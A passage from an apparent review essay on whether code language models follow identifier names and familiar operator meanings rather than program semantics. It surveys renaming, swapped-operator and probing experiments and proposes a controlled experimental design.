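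Larger models may have grown more confident in the wrong answer because they are better at predicting ordinary text, and the ordinary body is very likely after an ordinary description. The models were also never told that the code had to work, since the test only compared probabilities. But the chat models of the time did badly even when asked to pick the correct program of the two. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right less than 4% of the time, and two Claude models were right 10–18% of the time.

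*Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani, 2025) repeated this second version of the test on newer models. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly in 1.65% of cases and GPT-4.1 nano in 2.8%, which is roughly what a model that ignored the first line would score. Prompting them to reason step by step raised these figures to only 1.9% and 14.35%. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 94%, though on only a tenth of the test set. The failure therefore lasted for years in some models, but it isn't a limit of language models in general.

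### Familiar operators with new meanings

A model could overlook a single line at the top of a file. The change is much harder to miss in PLSemanticsBench. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this benchmark to give 11 models the complete formal rules of a small C-like language and ask for the final value of every variable in a program.

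They used three sets of rules. In the first, all symbols had their usual meanings. In the second, common operators had their meanings swapped, so that `+` subtracted and `<` meant "greater than". In the third, symbols from an obscure ancient script replaced the operators and keywords.

Comparing swapped operators with invented symbols separates the effect of conflicting meanings from the effect of unfamiliarity. A swapped `+` has an old meaning that the model must override, whereas an invented symbol is only unfamiliar. If unfamiliarity were the whole problem, the invented symbols should hurt performance more.

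These results are for the simplest collection, 162 programs that people adapted from coding exercises. Random strings replaced the variable names, so the names could neither help nor mislead.

| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, step by step | 78% | 2% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 93% | 21% | 72% |
| QwQ-32B | 98% | 71% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% |
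| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% |

Swapped meanings lowered scores more than new symbols did for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt contained all the rules, so a model that applied them perfectly would have lost no points in either case. GPT-4o-mini lost 40 points with new symbols and a further 36 with swapped meanings. Step-by-step reasoning greatly improved its score under the usual rules but didn't help with swapped ones.

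Thimmaiah and colleagues report that accuracy of up to 90% fell by as much as 40 to 60 points with changed rules and more complex programs. The drop varied far more between individual models than this summary suggests. The researchers wrote the rules in two notations. In the one not shown in the table, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B fell from 95% to 3% with swapped meanings, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99% to 98%.

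The notation also affected scores in ways that are hard to explain. With swapped meanings, QwQ-32B scored 71% in one notation and 7% in the other, but o3-mini did better in the notation where QwQ-32B scored 7%. A single score is therefore a poor measure of how strongly a model relies on the usual meanings.

Two checks rule out simpler explanations. In the first, models had to match individual rules with English descriptions, choosing from five options. Most were nearly perfect even with the swapped rules, so they could read the rules but not apply them reliably throughout a program. In the second, Thimmaiah and colleagues replaced the ancient script with symbols that each take up one token. GPT-4o-mini's step-by-step score went from 21.8% to 19.3%, so extra tokens hadn't caused its difficulty with new symbols. (Their main results give 27% for the first of these conditions, so a difference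 of two points means little.)

Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance also had limits. On computer-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, it scored 69% with the usual meanings, 49% with new symbols and 26% with swapped ones. A reader making a limited effort might show the same pattern, because every swapped operator is another chance to read it with its usual meaning by mistake.

#### When new symbols do more harm

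In a follow-up, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) asked open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters whether a program would run or stop with an error, and which rule any error violated. Contrary to the earlier result, new symbols reduced accuracy more than swapped meanings did. On the human-written programs, accuracy fell by a median of 32 points with new symbols and 19 with swapped meanings.

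The choice of errors probably explains much of this. Of the five kinds in the test, only division by zero directly involves an operator whose meaning had changed. The other four were taking a remainder after division by zero, using an undeclared variable, putting `break` outside a loop, and putting `continue` outside a loop. Programs that divide by zero made up a sixth of the dataset, so a model that missed all of them and nothing else would lose about 17 points, close to the median. The new symbols also replaced keywords such as `break` and `while`, which a model needs to recognize to detect two of the other errors.

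Two of the three strongest models still scored lower with swapped meanings than with new symbols. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, for example, scored 99% with the usual meanings, 98% with new symbols and 77% with swapped ones. The follow-up is therefore consistent with the earlier result about conflict, but it also shows that the effect of a change depends on which symbols the task requires.

### Edits that should change the next line

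Both of these tests redefine something programmers normally take for granted. Negating a condition is a more ordinary edit. In *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024) cut off Python solutions just after an `if` condition, so that the model had to write both branches. In a second version they negated the condition, for example by changing `>` to `<=`, so that the correct continuation had the two branches swapped.

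They also renamed variables, either with random five-character strings or by shuffling the existing names, so we can roughly compare the two kinds of edit. The figures below give the average change in a competition problem's pass rate, in percentage points, counting rises as well as falls.

| Model | Random names | Shuffled names | Negated condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | 16.9 | 21.2 | 30.9 |
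| Llama 2 70B | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.6 |
| Code Llama 34B | 16.5 | 18.1 | 32.0 |
| PaLM 2 340B | 15.6 | 17.9 | 27.3 |

Negating the condition had the largest effect, but this doesn't show that these models were most sensitive to meaning. A failure after renaming means that the model reacted to a change it should have ignored, whereas a model may fail after negation because it ignored the change. In one example that Hooda and colleagues print, StarCoder wrote exactly the same branches after the negation as before, so they were now wrong.

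But StarCoder paid some attention to conditions. In its training data, `>` was 3.8 times as common as `<=`. Changing `>` to `<=` affected correctness by 16.9 points, while the reverse change affected it by only 1.5. A model that ignored the operator would have repeated the old branches and failed in both cases. Hooda and colleagues found the same pattern for the other two pairs of operators they compared, which suggests that unfamiliar conditions caused some of the failures.

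#### Filling in a hidden operator

The clearest evidence that models can respond to such edits comes from smaller and older ones. Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, hid a comparison operator in Java code and had models fill the gap. They then swapped the two branches, which changes the right answer:

```java
if (a == b) { return true; } else { return false; }
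if (a != b) { return false; } else { return true; }
```

With the operator hidden, both lines contain the same words in a different order. A model that relied only on which words were present would fill both gaps in the same way, and get at least one of them wrong. These are the results for 1,425 examples:

| Model | Original code | Branches swapped | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 48.1% | 29.0% | 1.9% |
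| CodeBERT | 84.6% | 63.7% | 59.0% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 88.0% | 68.3% | 65.2% |

RoBERTa, which was trained on prose and not specifically on code, almost never got both the original and the swapped version right. GraphCodeBERT got both right about two thirds of the time. In another 23% of cases it got only the original right, so it still depended on the usual form. Some of its errors were near misses, such as `>` where the answer was `>=`.

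Replacing local variable names with placeholders lowered GraphCodeBERT's "both correct" figure by only half a percentage point, to 64.6%. The model also wasn't simply recalling the conditions from its training data. In 55% of the examples, neither version of the condition occurred in the training data that Ahmed and colleagues searched, and the model still got both right in 53% of those. It got both right in 85% of the examples where both versions did occur, so familiarity clearly helped.

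This task is much easier than tracing a program. The model is given the code on both sides of the gap and only six operators to choose from. An `if` statement with its branches swapped is also ordinary code, unlike `len(print(x))`. But the result is hard to reconcile with the view that models trained on program text learn only which words occur together.

#### Changing the description instead

In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) edited the English descriptions of 50 LeetCode problems, flipping words such as "max" to "min" and making up to ten changes in succession. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote solutions to the edited problems, and the researchers ran these on the original tests. A program that still passed had presumably solved the original problem.

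About 46% still passed. When the function was renamed `solved`, 34% did. Ismailov and Asanova argue that a descriptive name steers the model toward a familiar solution, and that without it the model follows the description more closely.

That may be right, but failing the old tests doesn't prove that a program solves the new problem. Between 8% and 15% of the problems went unsolved before any change, and removing the name also lowered scores when the researchers deleted words instead of flipping them. The original name still described the old task, so the prompt contradicted itself, and a model that followed the name wasn't necessarily ignoring meaning.

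### Measuring similarity between programs

Another approach compares a model's internal vectors for different versions of a program. *Is Next Token Prediction Sufficient for GPT?* (2024) introduces a task called logically equivalent code selection, in which a model should pick the program that does the same thing as the original. The researchers inferred each model's choice from its vectors instead of asking it to choose. They averaged the vectors that Code Llama and StarCoder computed for each program's tokens, and counted the program whose average was more similar to the original's as the model's choice.

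By this measure, a program was less similar to a copy of itself with abstract names than to a solution to a different problem. It was more similar to a broken copy with several lines shuffled than to another correct solution to the same problem. The researchers conclude that models treat code as an unordered collection of keywords.

The method is biased towards that conclusion. Averaging over tokens gives a lot of weight to which tokens are present and little to their order, so a shuffled program is bound to look similar to the original. The vectors could still contain information about order that the model uses to predict text. The two edits also differ greatly in size, since renaming can alter every line while shuffling changes no words.

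Ahmed and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They swapped the branches of an `if` statement and either changed the operator to match, which preserves behaviour, or left the operator alone, which changes it. The second version has one edit fewer, so its text is closer to the original. Even so, the vectors for the equivalent version were closer to the original. In GraphCodeBERT, the average distance was 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ for equivalent programs and 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ for non-equivalent ones.

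They used the vector of a special token at the start of the input instead of an average over all tokens, which may be one reason for the different result. But swapping the branches without correcting the operator usually produces code no programmer would write, so the larger distance in their comparison may partly reflect how odd the program looks.

### Putting both kinds of edit on one scale

Even a study that makes both kinds of edit can be hard to interpret. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) reports that models wrote worse tests after code was changed, and that edits which preserved behaviour lowered test quality less than edits which altered it. The researchers still conclude that models respond more to the form of a change than to its effect on behaviour. Comparing the two drops doesn't establish this, because there is no common scale for measuring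 changes in form against changes in meaning.

Whether "sensitive" refers to errors or to changed answers also matters. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model correctly predicts the output of 100 programs. Researchers then make two new versions of each program, one with renamed variables and one with an added `not` that changes the output.

| Edit | Ideal reader's answer changes | Model's answer changes | Model's errors |
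|---|---|---|---|
| New names | 0% | 15% | 15% |
| Added `not` | 100% | 80% | 20% |

(The table assumes that whenever the model changes its answer after the added `not`, the new answer is right.)

This model makes both kinds of mistake, and its renaming errors show that it depends on names. But its answer changes more than five times as often when the behaviour changes as when the names change, so it is not more sensitive to form than to meaning. Accuracy alone would show losses of 15 and 20 points and hide this difference, so an experiment has to record the answers themselves. It should also run the same prompt twice, since some models change their answers at random.

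Researchers could make the two kinds of edit more comparable in several ways, each of which gives the claim a slightly different meaning.

Researchers could change the same number of tokens in both edits. This is easy to check, but one token can matter far more than another. In Ismailov and Asanova's experiment, models given the original function name still passed 85% of the time after the description lost 90% of its words, but they passed 46% of the time after a few words were flipped. Per word changed, altering the meaning had a much larger effect than deleting text, even though Ismailov and Asanova describe the models as insensitive to meaning. The deletions probably did little harm because the models had memorized well-known problems.

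In the half-written loop from earlier, changing `count_positive` to `sum_positive` lowers the ideal reader's probability that the function counts from 93% to 3%. Researchers could look for an edit to the visible code that shifts this probability by the same amount, then check which edit changes the model's prediction more. If the renaming does, the model is giving names too much weight relative to code. This test is hard to apply to real programs because nobody knows their ideal probabilities, though a large collection of code could provide estimates.

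This kind of matching is impossible in execution prediction, because names don't affect an ideal reader's answer. The fair comparison for that task is between how often the model changes its answer when only the names change and how often it keeps its answer when the correct output changes.

Programmers also overlook small changes in code. *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (2026), which compares models' summaries before and after a change in the code's behaviour, cites research on "atoms of confusion", short patterns that even experienced developers misread. Researchers could test a model on renamings and behavioural edits that slow programmers down by the same amount or cause them to make the same number of errors.

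However, people and models don't find the same things hard. Look-alike names, for example, trouble both, but for different reasons. Matching edits by how hard people find them would therefore support a claim about how models differ from programmers, such as that renaming hurts a model's performance more than a person's, but not a claim about form and meaning as such.

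## Evidence from inside models and from retraining

Suppose a model reads the version of the vowel counter called `count_consonants` and answers 4 for "planet". It may never have worked out what the loop does, or it may have worked out that the loop counts vowels but followed the name anyway. Both lead to the same output, so it's hard to tell them apart by testing behaviour.

Besides running renaming experiments, researchers can examine a model's activations, the vectors of numbers the network computes for each token at each layer. They can also train a model differently and see whether its sensitivity to names goes away.

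### Reading a variable's role from activations

Researchers usually examine activations by probing. They run the model on many programs, save the activations, and train a simple classifier (the probe) to predict some property of each program from its activations. If the probe does well on programs it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about that property in a form that a simple classifier can extract.

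However, the model may not use that information, because a vector of several thousand numbers can contain patterns that don't affect any later layer. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely tends to accompany the property, such as the word "total" in the name of a variable that holds a running total.

In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) probed for variable roles, Jorma Sajaniemi's classification of how programmers use variables. One of the eleven roles is the stepper, which moves through predictable values, like a counter that goes up by one on each pass through a loop. A gatherer accumulates the values it meets, like a running sum. A walker goes through the items of a collection, as `letter` does in the vowel counter.

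Variable roles suit this question because renaming a variable doesn't change its role, but a small edit to one line can. If `total += result` becomes `total = result`, `total` no longer accumulates results and only holds the latest one.

Vasson and colleagues built a tool that labelled the roles of variables in 126,926 source files. They trained probes on five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. Each probe had to distinguish variables with a certain role from similar-looking variables without it. On average, the probes ranked a random variable with the role above a random one without it about 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

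Replacing the variable's name with a neutral one lowered the probes' scores by only 0.6 to 1.7 points, to about 88%. On the same examples, a classifier that used only the letters in the name fell from 60% to 49%, and one that used only the text of the code fell from 74% to 72%. So most of what the probes detected didn't come from the variable's own name. But the researchers renamed only that one variable and left the other names and the comments in place, a much milder change than most renaming experiments make.

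They also tested 1,698 edits that changed a variable's role. The probes scored the original version higher than the edited one in 81% to 88% of cases, compared with 75% for the classifier that used the text. But the scores often didn't fall far enough to change the probe's yes-or-no answer, so the probes still assigned the old role to about 70% of the edited variables.

The probes rejected about 30% of the edited variables and, judging by the published accuracy figures, about 5% of the originals, so changing the role changed about a quarter of the verdicts. Neutral names changed the verdict for 11% of the variables that had the role. The activations therefore seem to respond more to what a variable does than to what it is called, though the comparison is rough because the two tests used different samples.

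The result also depends on where researchers read the activations. At the variable's name in the edited statement, the probes ranked the original above the edited version only 50% to 59% of the time. The model processes code from left to right, so at that point it often hasn't reached the part of the line that determines the variable's role. At the end of the statement, the figure was 79% to 92%. For the main results, the researchers inserted another mention of the variable after the statement, such as `print(total)`, and read the activations there.

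A model can contain this information without being able to report it. Vasson and colleagues also gave models the definition of a role, the code and eight worked examples, and asked whether a variable had that role. Gemma 3 12B was right about 66% of the time, while the probes averaged 83% on a similar set of variables. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the probes were trained on thousands of examples and the model had to apply an unfamiliar definition.

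### Weak links between names and syntax in older models

An earlier paper, *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (Anand, Verma and colleagues, 2024), reported less encouraging results. It examined models from 2020 to 2023 with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters, including CodeBERT and CodeGen. The researchers compared each attention head's links between tokens with two kinds of links in the same program, those between tokens close together in the syntax tree and those between variables whose values depend on each other. Even the best heads recovered no more than about 40% of the syntax links and 55% of the variable links.

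They then separated identifiers from syntactic tokens such as keywords, operators and brackets. In `for letter in text:`, the link between `letter` and `text` joins two identifiers, the link between `for` and `in` joins two syntactic tokens, and the link between `for` and `letter` joins one of each. The models captured links within each group but, Anand and colleagues conclude, not between the groups. The activations also contained too little information to distinguish types of identifier, such as function names and parameters.

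A model with this weakness could recognise that a name recurs but would struggle to identify its grammatical role. It would then rely more on the word's ordinary meaning, so renaming should do more harm. This would help explain the drops, but Anand and colleagues measured links between tokens, not accuracy after renaming.

Their method may also miss some links. They selected the best head in each layer, but a network can spread information over several heads or pass it through an intermediate token. The results depend heavily on the cut-off for counting a link. Earlier studies counted only attention weights above 0.3, which excluded more than 99.5% of the weights, so Anand and colleagues lowered the cut-off to 0.05. By their measure, models with billions of parameters encoded less about code than much smaller ones. Larger models generally write better programs, which is hard to reconcile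 with this result unless the measure leaves out something important.

The probes for variable roles suggest that newer models do connect a variable with the operations around it. The two studies tested different things, so their results don't contradict each other, but the older study provides little evidence about current models.

### Changing the activations

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change the model's activations and see whether the output changes. Vasson and colleagues did this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation vector into a few components from a list of many thousands. They chose components associated with particular roles, then either added one to the activations or removed it from the network while Gemma models wrote solutions to MBPP problems.

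These are the results of removal, for cases where the model's original program contained the role:

| Model | Cases | Role disappeared | Role disappeared and program passed its tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 91 | 41 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 109 | 72 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 187 | 131 | 15 |

A correct program can often do without a given role, so the numbers in the last column could have been much higher. When the role disappeared, the program usually didn't work. Removing random components instead produced almost as many working programs without the role, and the differences of 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points could be due to chance.

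Adding components did little. In Gemma 2 2B, the components the researchers chose as representative produced the missing role in only 10% to 19% of cases. In another experiment, they looked for the strength of addition that most often added a role to a program that still passed its tests, excluding any strength that reduced the total number of passing programs. In ten of eleven combinations of model and role, the best strength was zero, which means adding nothing.

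Although the probes could identify a variable's role, changing the associated components did not reliably control that role in working code. The models may still use information about roles, since the chosen components may be a poor match for whatever later layers use. The models were also weak at the task even without any intervention, with Gemma 3 4B solving only 14 of the 121 problems. But the probing results alone can't establish that a model uses information about roles when it writes code.

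Another experiment had more success with type prediction. Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, edited programs step by step until a model predicted the wrong type. If x⁺ is a prompt that the model gets right, x⁻ is the edited version, and A(x) is the activation at the prompt's last token in a given layer, they calculated

steering vector = average over pairs of [A(x⁺) − A(x⁻)]

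They then added this vector to the activations at the same layer. This restored type predictions that the edits had disrupted, according to Vasson and colleagues' summary. The vector is an average over many programs, so it can't contain the right answer for each one. Unless it only pushes the model towards common types, the model must still have had much of the information it needed. This supports the possibility that a model can process code correctly up to a point and still give the wrong answer.

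#### Following a misleading word through the network

Abdelsalam and colleagues used activation patching to study conflicts between words and code. They ran a model on two prompts that differed in one or two places, such as "even" versus "odd". Then they copied a single activation vector from one run into the other, at the same token and layer, and checked whether the model's preferred answer shifted.

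In the early layers, copying had the most effect at the altered word or piece of code. In the middle layers, the effect moved to a few tokens between that point and the end of the prompt, and in the late layers it moved to the end, where the model produces its answer. When the models wrote unit tests, the information also reached the unfinished check just before the expected value.

This is direct evidence that a misleading word can cause the wrong answer. The paired prompts had the same number of tokens, so extra tokens can't explain the error. But edits to the code showed the same pattern, so the models evidently carried information from both the word and the code towards the answer. Patching shows where that information travels, but not why the answer follows the word in one program and the code in another.

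### Practice with renamed code

Retraining is another way to test why renaming lowers a model's accuracy. If training on renamed code removes the drop, the model had learned its sensitivity to names from ordinary code and was able to work without the original names. If the drop remains, the conclusion is weaker, because more training or a different kind might have removed it.

Attempts to correct existing models have had limited success. In the Face/Off experiments, prompts with warnings or examples didn't restore the models' original performance, and fine-tuning also left a gap between naming conditions. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained GraphCodeBERT on randomly renamed code, it still fell about eight points short at matching equivalent programs. GraphCodeBERT also learns how data moves through a program, so information about structure didn't close the gap either.

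For *ObscuraCoder*, Paul, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch, with between 255 million and 2.8 billion parameters, on 272 billion tokens. They collected about 55 million pairs of original and obfuscated files in seven programming languages. A tool had replaced up to 90% of the names in the obfuscated files with placeholders such as `VAR_0` and `FUNC_0`. The models learned to translate between the two versions in both directions, and also trained on ordinary code, obfuscated code and prose. For comparison, the researchers trained models of the same sizes on the same number of tokens without obfuscated code.

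They tested both kinds of model on ReCode's altered versions of HumanEval. These are the pass@1 scores of the largest models when the code in the prompt had been changed:

| Change to the code | Ordinary training | ObscuraCoder | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable name suggested by CodeBERT | 36.0% | 45.0% | 9.0 |
| Random variable name | 25.8% | 38.1% | 12.4 |
| Variable renamed `VAR_0` | 15.0% | 23.3% | 8.3 |
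| `for` and `while` loops exchanged | 34.1% | 44.9% | 10.8 |
| Two sides of an operation swapped | 36.2% | 47.6% | 11.4 |
| Code that never runs inserted | 10.2% | 17.0% | 6.8 |

Every score rose, including those for changes unrelated to names, so ObscuraCoder was better at writing code in general. This may be partly because its training data were more varied, since the ordinary model was trained on its collection of code twice. ObscuraCoder's higher score on renamed code therefore doesn't show that it relies less on names.

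The size of the drop would be more informative, but these results don't include scores with the original names. CodeBERT's suggested names are usually plausible, so they are a rough substitute. Compared with CodeBERT's names, random names lowered the ordinary model's score by 10.2 points and ObscuraCoder's by 6.9. ObscuraCoder's training seems to have reduced the effect of random names but not removed it.

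ObscuraCoder had seen vast numbers of placeholders like `VAR_0` in training, yet `VAR_0` lowered its score by 21.7 points compared with plausible names, slightly more than the ordinary model's 21.0. StarCoder2 3B, another code model in the comparison, lost only 8.3 points. `VAR_0` may have prompted ObscuraCoder to obfuscate the rest of the file too. In a Python example printed by Paul and colleagues, the obfuscation tool replaced even the built-in function `len` with `FUNC_4`. A model that continued ordinary code in that style would call functions that don't exist. Paul and colleagues don't report whether this happened, but it would be easy to check in the models' outputs.

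Adding this training late helped very little. When Paul and colleagues trained the finished ordinary model on another 8 billion tokens of translation pairs, its average over the six changes rose only from 26.2% to 26.9%, compared with 36.0% for ObscuraCoder. They conclude that models need this kind of training early. However, ObscuraCoder had trained on 88 billion tokens of obfuscated code and translation pairs, so the difference could also come from the amount of training.

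### A network that treats names as interchangeable

Işık and Li designed a transformer that can't favour one name over another, instead of relying on training to prevent this. The network makes a separate copy of the input for each interchangeable name. In the copy for `total`, for example, one marker replaces every `total` and a different marker replaces all the other variable names. The network processes all the copies with the same weights and shares information between them by averaging.

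Renaming the variables only changes which copy belongs to which name. The average doesn't depend on the order of the copies, so the result is the same apart from the names. If f is a renaming and M(x) is the model's output for an input x, this means

M(f(x)) = f(M(x))

Işık and Li prove that this holds for every input. They argue that prompts and more varied training data can't solve the problem in ordinary networks, which learn a separate vector for each token. That is true if the aim is a guarantee, but separate vectors allow a network to treat names differently without forcing it to. The small network that Wu and colleagues trained had ordinary vectors for its variable names and still learned to track them.

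To measure how far a model falls short of the guarantee, Işık and Li use a score called alpha-covariance. Researchers give the model n renamed versions of the same problem, translate the names in its answers back, and count the number of different answers, u:

alpha-covariance = 1 − (u − 1) / (n − 1)

Ten versions that produce three different answers score 1 − 2/9, or about 0.78. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores a perfect 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

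Işık and Li tested their design on copying sequences and on two kinds of logic problem, and it outperformed GPT-5.2 on one of them. In logic, the name of a variable carries no information, so the network loses nothing by ignoring it. They didn't test it on code, where names usually do carry information. The extra copies would also require a lot of computation in a long program with hundreds of names.

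#### What a model gives up by ignoring names

In the invented example of the half-written loop, a reader who used the function's name was right 95% of the time, and one who ignored it was right 60% of the time. A network that treated function names as interchangeable could be right at most 60% of the time. It would predict execution just as well, because the code determines the answer, and misleading names would no longer cause errors. But it would be worse at completing code without a full description, which programmers often ask models to do.

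One compromise would be to make only local variables interchangeable and let the network read function names normally. Shen and colleagues found that replacing a local variable harmed the models' code summaries least, so this compromise would probably lose less information. Function names could still mislead the model, however.

ObscuraCoder avoided this tradeoff because it was also trained on ordinary code and could still use informative names. On a set of unaltered programming problems in five languages, the largest version solved 23.6% on the first attempt, compared with 16.7% for the model with ordinary training.

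## Designing an experiment that tells the explanations apart

A drop after renaming has five possible explanations: lost information, misleading words, memorisation, the difficulty of processing unfamiliar names, and faulty grading. None of the experiments described so far can separate all five, because each left out at least one comparison. For example, Face/Off had no unrelated names to compare with its misleading ones, and the TLA+ experiments had no misleading names at all. A single code generation experiment could include every comparison without being especially large.

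### The task and its versions

Each task gives the model a description and the first part of a function. The model writes the rest, and hidden tests run the result. The half-written loop from earlier can serve as an example:

```python
def count_positive(numbers):
    """Return how many of the numbers are greater than zero."""
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > 0:
```

A correct continuation adds 1 to `total` and returns it after the loop. The prompt has to include some code, because otherwise it would contain hardly any names to change.

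Every task appears under six sets of names:

| Names | Function | Parameter | Running value | Loop variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | `count_positive` | `numbers` | `total` | `n` |
| Synonyms | `tally_positive` | `values` | `result` | `v` |
| Neutral placeholders | `func0` | `var0` | `var1` | `var2` |
| Unrelated | `garden_window` | `bridges` | `teapot` | `cloud` |
| Misleading | `sum_positive` | `amounts` | `subtotal` | `amount` |
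| Own names permuted | `numbers` | `total` | `n` | `count_positive` |

The unrelated names should match the misleading ones in their number of tokens and in how often they occur in public code. The main remaining difference is then that the misleading names suggest a specific wrong program. (The names in the table only illustrate the idea, and a real experiment would have to check them against a tokenizer and a large collection of code.)

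Permuting a program's own names keeps the same words in the prompt but attaches them to the wrong things. Shen and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5-turbo for one-sentence summaries of code. The summaries' overlap with the true descriptions scored 18.8 with the original names, 16.9 with permuted names, 15.0 with placeholders and 12.8 with names borrowed from another program. The program's own names evidently helped even when misassigned, at least on a score that counts shared words.

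Two further edits leave the names alone. One changes only the layout, for example by adding spaces that Python ignores in as many places as the renaming changes. Edits unrelated to names can also lower accuracy sharply. When Shen and colleagues inserted code that never runs, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy at matching code with descriptions fell from 78.3% to 64.0%, while the other three models lost less than a percentage point. Without such a control, a researcher could mistake a general sensitivity to edits for reliance on names.

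The other edit changes the meaning of the visible code by turning `n > 0` into `n <= 0`. The description still asks for the positive numbers, so the same tests apply, but the continuation now has to skip the numbers that meet the condition. A model that writes the usual `total += 1` will count the wrong numbers. To make a renaming of similar size, the experimenter can rename only `total`, which also occurs once in the prompt. The two edits are then similar in length, although the previous tests of meaning showed that no common scale makes them equal in every respect.

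Half of the prompts have the full description. The others have a reduced one, such as "Return a number calculated from the list", which leaves the names as the best evidence for whether to count or add. The meaning-changing edit needs the full description, because with a reduced one it would change the task itself.

Finally, half of the tasks are old public ones and half are new. The new ones should stay unpublished until the models under test have finished training, and should be about as difficult as the old ones. Asjad compared old and new functions by length, branching, loop depth and number of variables. Asjad also warns that an author who knows the hypothesis may unintentionally write functions that favour it. It is better to have the new tasks written by someone who doesn't know the hypothesis.

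This design requires about 47,000 short completions per model, with 400 old and 400 new tasks, five sets of names for each kind of renaming, and two runs of the original prompts.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what would happen if each explanation were the only one at work. Every row compares the edited prompts with prompts that have the original names and the same kind of description. The tasks are old and the description is full unless otherwise noted. "Tie" marks matching predictions within a row, and the last column gives the condition that separates them.

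| Edit | Lost information | Misleading words | Memorisation | Processing cost | Faulty grading | What separates the ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | no drop | small drop | drop (tie) | no drop | drop (tie) | new tasks |
| Placeholders | no drop | no drop | drop (tie) | drop (tie) | drop (tie) | new tasks and a known correct solution |
| Unrelated names | no drop | no drop | drop (tie) | drop (tie) | drop (tie) | new tasks and a known correct solution |
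| Misleading names | no drop | drop (tie) | drop (tie) | drop (tie) | drop (tie) | matched unrelated names |
| Own names permuted | no drop | drop (tie) | drop (tie) | small drop | drop (tie) | new tasks and a known correct solution |
| Placeholders, reduced description | drop (tie) | no drop | drop (tie) | drop (tie) | drop (tie) | full description |
| Layout only | no drop | no drop | small drop (tie) | small drop (tie) | no drop | new tasks |
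| Condition negated | no drop | no drop | old continuation | scattered errors | no drop | no tie |

Faulty grading is the easiest explanation to check. The experimenter runs the tests on a correct solution that uses the new names. If the solution fails, the tests are faulty. This check needs no model, so it should come first.

A model can't have memorized the solutions to new tasks, so if its performance still drops when names are replaced with unrelated ones, the names themselves cause the drop. But new tasks only rule out memory of whole tasks, and the model may still rely on idioms. Researchers could test for this by dividing the new tasks into those with a conventional solution and those with an unusual one. If idioms matter, renaming should reduce performance more on the conventional group.

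Misleading names lower accuracy both because they are unfamiliar and because they suggest a wrong program. The matched unrelated names show how much of the drop comes from unfamiliarity. As a second check, if the model is following the name, a program that fails after the function is renamed `sum_positive` should often pass tests for adding up positive numbers.

If renaming still makes the code harder for the model to process, comparing two more versions can show why. One version uses look-alike strings as variable names, and the other uses strings that are equally long and rare but easy to tell apart. A difference in performance between the two would suggest that the model has trouble keeping track of variables.

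In practice several explanations may apply at once, so the analysis has to subtract one condition from another. These scores are invented, with the full description throughout:

| Tasks | Original names | Unrelated names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90% | 81% | 71% |
| New | 80% | 77% | 67% |

Misleading names lower the score on old tasks by 19 points. Unrelated names lower it by 3 points on new tasks, because the code is harder to process. They lower it by 9 on old tasks, so memory accounts for the other 6. Misleading names lower the score by a further 10 points on both old and new tasks, which is the effect of their meaning. Someone who had tested only old tasks with misleading names could have attributed all 19 points to any one of these three causes.

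This arithmetic assumes that the effects are additive. The equal 10-point differences support that here, but if they had been 4 and 15 points, there would be no single figure for the effect of misleading words.

### Checking the edits

Edits that researchers describe as preserving a program's behavior often change it. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, found 28 publications that used such edits, 25 of which renamed variables. They tried 39 published edits on C and C++ functions and inspected up to 20 results for each. They found that 23 of the edits changed what the code did.

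One tool moved the declaration of a loop counter inside the first loop, so a second loop used a variable that no longer existed. A renaming tool overlooked processor instructions embedded in some of the functions. Hort and colleagues ran the tools on different code from what the tools' developers had used, which explains some of the faults, but anyone who borrows a tool for a new experiment does the same.

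In 49% of cases, the remaining 16 edits still changed the verdicts of two small models that detect security flaws. The most widely applicable of these edits altered only spacing, comments or code that never runs, which is another reason to include a layout control.

For the design described here, the checks would run in this order:

1. Join the visible code to its hidden remainder, rename the whole program and confirm that it parses.
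2. Confirm that each use of a name still refers to the same definition, and that no new name hides a built-in function such as `sum`.
3. Run both versions on many inputs, including ones that cause errors, and compare the results.
4. For the negated condition, confirm that the old continuation now fails at least one test.

The last check matters because an edit that looks important may have no effect on behaviour. Bisharat and colleagues faced the same problem when they altered specifications to test their grading program. They kept an altered version only if the model checker found a different number of reachable states.

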